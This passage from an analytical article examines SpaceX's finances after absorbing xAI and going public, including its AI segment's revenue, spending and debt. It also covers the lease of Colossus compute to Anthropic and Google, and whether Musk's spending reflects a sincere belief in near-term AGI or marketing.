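xAI's earlier backers had a much larger cushion against a fall in the share price. After a share split in May, each xAI share had become about 0.72 of a SpaceX share. An investor who bought at the Series B price of $11.97 therefore held stock worth about $97 at the offer price, eight times the original investment. Even Series E investors would lose money only if SpaceX fell below about $105.

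The shares peaked at $211 within days of the sale (Fortune, 2026) but had fallen to $125.33 by the close on 4 August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). At that price, buyers in the public sale had lost 7%, while Series E investors were still up 19%.

The new shareholders had recovered their losses by October. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, estimated that Musk's plan to give every child in America a share would cost $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies a share price of about $146.

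### What the AI business earns and spends

| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital expenditure | Share of SpaceX's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 billion | −$4.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | −$1.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 50% |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | 61% |
| January to March 2026 | | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion | 76% |
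| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | −$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion | 86% |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | About +$0.5 billion (estimate) | $16.4 billion | 84% |

The AI segment's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips) was about four times its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about $40 billion, more than three times the total for all of 2025.

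SpaceX's AI revenue more than tripled in the second quarter from a year earlier (Engadget, *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, 2026). The AI segment still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX as a whole burned $16 billion of cash that quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion (Peers, *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*).

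In the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled from the previous quarter to $7.6 billion and overtook Starlink's. Advertising, once X's main business, brought in only $538 million of that, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to renting out computing capacity, its purchase of the coding-software company Cursor and wider use of Grok.

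The AI segment probably made its first quarterly operating profit since the merger. SpaceX's total operating profit was $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from the satellite business. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together, and AI must have earned more than that if the rocket business lost money again. A second estimate, based on costs, puts the AI profit at about $0.6 billion. AI costs rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier, and they had averaged $2.4 billion a quarter in 2025.

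An operating profit of that size is far too small to pay for the construction. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the quarter, and at that rate the $75 billion from the share sale would last less than a year. Analysts expect spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, according to figures Gerut quotes from Melissa Otto of S&P Global.

Outsiders can't easily judge how long the new revenue will last. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained to the US securities regulator in June 2026 about omissions from SpaceX's filing. The third-quarter filing doesn't identify the industries of the company's cloud customers, EconoTimes reports. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI boom ultimately depends on businesses outside the technology sector paying for AI. If most of SpaceX's cloud customers are other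 AI companies, its income depends on the same boom as its spending. Either side can also end SpaceX's rental contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, while the latest Valor lease runs for five years.

SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, almost all of it the bridge loan and the debt to Valor. If SpaceX sold the full $25 billion of June bonds and repaid the bridge loan, the bonds and the third Valor lease would bring the total to roughly $40 billion. The November financing would take the total above $80 billion once the chips arrive, if the new leases also count as debt.

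Otto's forecast shows debt rising from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. But the 2025 figure matches SpaceX's total liabilities in the prospectus, which include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments. Debt and finance leases were $22.9 billion, so the forecast overstates how much SpaceX had borrowed by 2025, and its 2029 figure may also include other liabilities.

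## Does the spending show belief in near-term AGI, or serve as marketing?

Spending is evidence of a belief only to the extent that people without that belief would be less likely to spend the money. If a person who expects AGI by 2027 has a 90% chance of building Colossus and a person who doubts it has a 60% chance, learning that the data centre exists should raise the odds that its owner expects AGI that soon by a factor of only 1.5. If the doubter's chance were 5%, the odds would rise 18-fold.

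The chance that Musk would have built Colossus without believing his AGI dates looks closer to 60% than to 5%, because he could have had other reasons to build. He may expect demand for AI to be large whenever AGI comes, so that computing capacity earns money either way. He may also think investors will pay for an AI story, and that a giant data centre makes the story credible. He could hold both of these beliefs and still believe his dates. The spending is therefore poor evidence that he believes his dates, though it is good evidence that he expects high demand for computing.

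### The case for conviction

xAI built long before it had the revenue to justify building. Its capital expenditure in 2024 was about twice the AI segment's revenue. It also paid heavily for speed, borrowing at 12.5% and running gas turbines while it waited for the grid. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 would have had less reason to do that. And Musk put his own fortune at risk when he merged xAI into SpaceX.

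SpaceX also argues in its prospectus that more compute directly improves a model's intelligence, and that the main limits on AI's growth are physical: chips, data centres and power. If that is right, a company that waits for customers before it builds will have a worse model and fewer customers.

But that reasoning works for any date. Building quickly is also profitable without AGI when capacity is scarce, since a data centre that opens a year early can earn an extra year's rent. Outside investors and lenders supplied most of the money and carried most of the risk, while Musk kept control of how to spend it.

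The early spending is the best evidence that Musk believed AGI was near. In 2024 xAI had no large tenant for Colossus, so he was betting on Grok or on investors. By 2026 he could build for customers who had already signed contracts.

### The case for marketing

Marcus charges that Musk's errors always favour his share price. A forecaster who made honest mistakes would sometimes be too pessimistic, but all of Musk's AGI deadlines that have passed were too early. The timing of his forecasts also looks self-serving. In 2022, before he had an AI company, Musk expected AGI in 2029. In 2024, a year in which xAI raised $13 billion, he expected it in 2025.

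ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts could explain that shift, since many researchers with nothing to sell also moved their dates earlier. Musk was also optimistic before xAI existed, as his missed 2020 forecast shows. A sincere optimist and a salesman would both predict dates that are too early, so we can't tell from his errors alone which he is. Private remarks are better evidence. In December 2025 he gave xAI's staff a date as early as the ones he gave the public, which is some evidence that he is sincere, though a chief executive also has reasons to excite his staff.

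Gizmodo raises a different inconsistency. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he founded xAI the same month. He may have feared AI and concluded that building it himself was safer. But a pause would also have given a new company time to catch up.

### The case for rivalry

Musk has told his staff that they are behind in AI. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that in August 2026 he renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also told staff that only revenue per GPU matters for competitiveness, "not benchmarks", and that a company that can't pay for its GPUs will go bankrupt or become "a computer rental company".

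These remarks deserve more weight than his speeches, because he had nothing to gain from investors by making them. They suggest that he didn't expect xAI to reach AGI first. That doesn't contradict the forecast he posted on 31 August, which was about AI in general.

SpaceX's purchase of the coding-software company Cursor fits an effort to catch up. In April 2026 SpaceX bought an option to acquire Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Dropping the option would have cost $10 billion in fees, so SpaceX was largely committed before it went public. It wanted Cursor's records of how programmers prompt, edit and correct AI-written code, which it expects to improve Grok. The deal also gave Musk a direct reason to want a high share price, because paying $60 billion takes about 444 million shares at $135 each but 571 million at $105.

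Rivalry alone doesn't explain why Musk rents computers to the companies he is trying to catch. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Elon Musk, Kingmaker* suggests that he has settled for deciding who wins. Anthropic is the main competitor of OpenAI, whose chief executive he was suing. Musk denies that he has settled, and wrote in May, "I will never give up. Never," according to AFP's report in The Standard.

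### Renting Colossus to Anthropic and Google

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. Three months earlier Musk had called Anthropic "evil". By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX has since grown much larger. At the end of September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that put its maximum value at $84.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October, which raises the maximum to $120.5 billion.

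| Tenant | Terms as of | GPUs | Monthly fee | Ends | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2026 | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| Google | June 2026 | About 110,000 | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | 90 days' notice, from 2027 |
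| Reflection AI | June 2026 | | $150 million | 2029 | |

The Google terms come from a regulatory filing that The Next Web reported a week before SpaceX went public. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) traces them to a free writing prospectus, which supplements the main prospectus. The New York Times put Google's payments lower, at about $800 million a month. This may be because SpaceX did not deliver all the chips by the 30 September deadline, in which case the contract lets Google take fewer chips at a lower fee. Musk says Google wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

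Google's contract differs as evidence from Anthropic's first one. Its full fee started four months after the announcement, and Cape Fear Advisors infer from the delay that SpaceX hadn't yet built the capacity. If so, SpaceX was building for a customer, which it could have done without any view about AGI.

The three tenants would together pay almost $4.2 billion a month at full delivery, about three-quarters of what the AI business spent each month on construction and equipment in the third quarter.

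### Why Colossus 1 was available

*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk said he was comfortable leasing the site because training had already moved to Colossus II. That explanation covers the deal as Anthropic first announced it, but not the roughly 100,000 GPUs that SpaceX added within weeks, which must be at Colossus II. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic was taking GB200s there, and Colossus II's first cluster had only about 110,000 of them, so SpaceX apparently rented out nearly the whole cluster.

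Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, gave Axios a blunter explanation, saying that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". The first version of the prospectus supports him. In it, SpaceX wrote that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity", but the June version replaced "unused" with "a portion of". Axios also cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though that figure is hard to interpret because even busy chips run well below their theoretical maximum.

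A third explanation is that the hardware caused problems. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that engineers had trouble linking the site to campuses more than 10 miles away, and that its ageing network and mix of chip generations added to the difficulty. In training, thousands of GPUs work on the same step and then exchange results, so slow chips and connections delay all the others. These problems affect inference much less, because separate groups of GPUs can answer separate users. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference.

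These accounts are compatible. The old site was awkward for the next round of training, and Grok had too few users to fill its capacity with inference. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year, compared with more than $40 billion for Anthropic (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

The marketing explanation accounts for the deal's timing. Analysts told Roytburg that SpaceX made the deal because of the coming share sale, since it gave the company a famous customer just before investors set a price. Axios adds that the deal spared the company a write-down of several billion dollars on idle chips.

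### Would someone who expects AGI by 2027 rent to a rival?

If AGI is a year or so away and the first company to build it will gain enormously, GPUs are worth far more for training than for renting out. A chief executive who believed this about his own company would keep every chip that could help.

The exit clause is the best reply to the argument that leasing GPUs to Anthropic shows doubt about near-term AGI. In May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice and wrote that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's". Under the June terms, SpaceX could have had its GPUs back by early November 2026, in time for a large training run in 2027. Musk also claimed a right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract includes one.

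That reply is weaker now because, under the October terms, SpaceX can't recover the capacity until April and the end of May 2027, seven to nine months before Musk's deadline. SpaceX also cited the clause when the US securities regulator asked why it hadn't filed the contracts, arguing that it didn't substantially depend on a deal either side could end so easily. It added that other customers would readily take the capacity. In the third quarter, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

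SpaceX has also been renting out more capacity as the deadline approaches. If Anthropic pays the same price per GPU as Google for the capacity it has added since June, it is getting about 220,000 more GPUs. Anthropic and Google would then be renting about 655,000 in total, more than two-thirds of the roughly 950,000 that the two sites could hold by February 2027. This estimate is rough because neither company has published the new number of GPUs.

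Musk could still believe his dates if he expects Anthropic or Google to build AGI by the end of 2027 and prefers to collect rent from the winner. But the rentals are hard to reconcile with a belief that xAI will build it by then. They fit the 10% chance of reaching AGI that he gave Grok 5 in 2025 much better than they fit his later, more confident remarks.

### Does the rent repay the cost in a month?

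PitchBook calculated that SpaceX would recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the calculation uses an early draft of the prospectus, which put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would cost $810 million, or about 20 days of Anthropic's original rent. This applies Colossus II's cost per megawatt to Colossus 1's capacity. Using the 430 megawatts of the two Colossus II clusters instead gives $1.16 billion, still less than a month's rent.

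The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the GPUs. A megawatt powers about 500 GPUs at Colossus II, so the figure would mean $5,400 per GPU, including the building, power and cooling. Anthropic was paying about $3,850 per GPU every month, and nobody would rent at that price if they could buy for $5,400. In its June prospectus, SpaceX claims low "data center construction costs" per megawatt and discusses the cost of computing hardware separately.

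SpaceX hasn't published what it pays for a chip, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The AI segment's capital expenditure from 2023 to March 2026 was $26.5 billion, and the finished clusters at both sites held about 450,000 GPUs, which works out to $59,000 per GPU including all other capital costs. At that price, the 325,000 GPUs in the June deal cost about $19 billion, which the rent would repay in 15 months, or about 20 months if electricity and staff use up a quarter of it. The true cost per GPU may be lower, because some of the $26.5 billion paid for later phases. Ignoring running costs, each $10,000 off the cost per GPU shortens repayment by 2.6 months.

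Even 20 months is quick for a contract that could last three years. So if Musk foresaw the demand, he could have thought Colossus was a good investment without expecting AGI. The risk is that Anthropic leaves early. Under the June terms, it could have left after about six months, having paid less than $7.5 billion.

### What SpaceX tells investors

Musk faces little legal risk for what he says on X, but investors can sue SpaceX over false statements in its prospectus. The prospectus is still very ambitious about AI. SpaceX estimates that it could serve a total market of $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. The largest part, $22.7 trillion, is AI applications for businesses. The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about one eight-thousandth of the estimated AI market.

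SpaceX is much more modest in its warnings, describing its AI business as "in a relatively early stage" and its strategy as still developing. It hopes to launch data centres into orbit from 2028, but warns that this and other projects rely on unproven or nonexistent technology and "may not achieve commercial viability".

The prospectus summary gives no date for AGI, and the glossary doesn't define the term, though it defines words as basic as "watt". This is weak evidence about what Musk believes, because lawyers would have advised even a sincere believer to leave the date out. Still, SpaceX did print ambitious dates for its rockets and orbital data centres.

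The market estimate supports the marketing case more than the warnings do, because it helped sell shares and Musk gains more than anyone from a high share price. His holdings include 1.3 billion restricted shares, worth about $176 billion at the offer price, which he keeps only if he meets performance and other conditions.

### Musk's support for slowing down

In September 2026 Musk endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of AI. SpaceX's building plans grew afterwards, with the Southaven expansion and the $44 billion GPU financing coming later that autumn. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SpaceX also plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Texas and Arizona. Meanwhile, the company cut AI projects, ending a tutoring programme and disbanding the team behind Grok's image tools.

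Musk could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, since that would only put xAI further behind. But endorsing a slowdown required no sacrifice from him, and a general slowdown would help xAI catch up. Delaying a data centre would have been better evidence of his beliefs.
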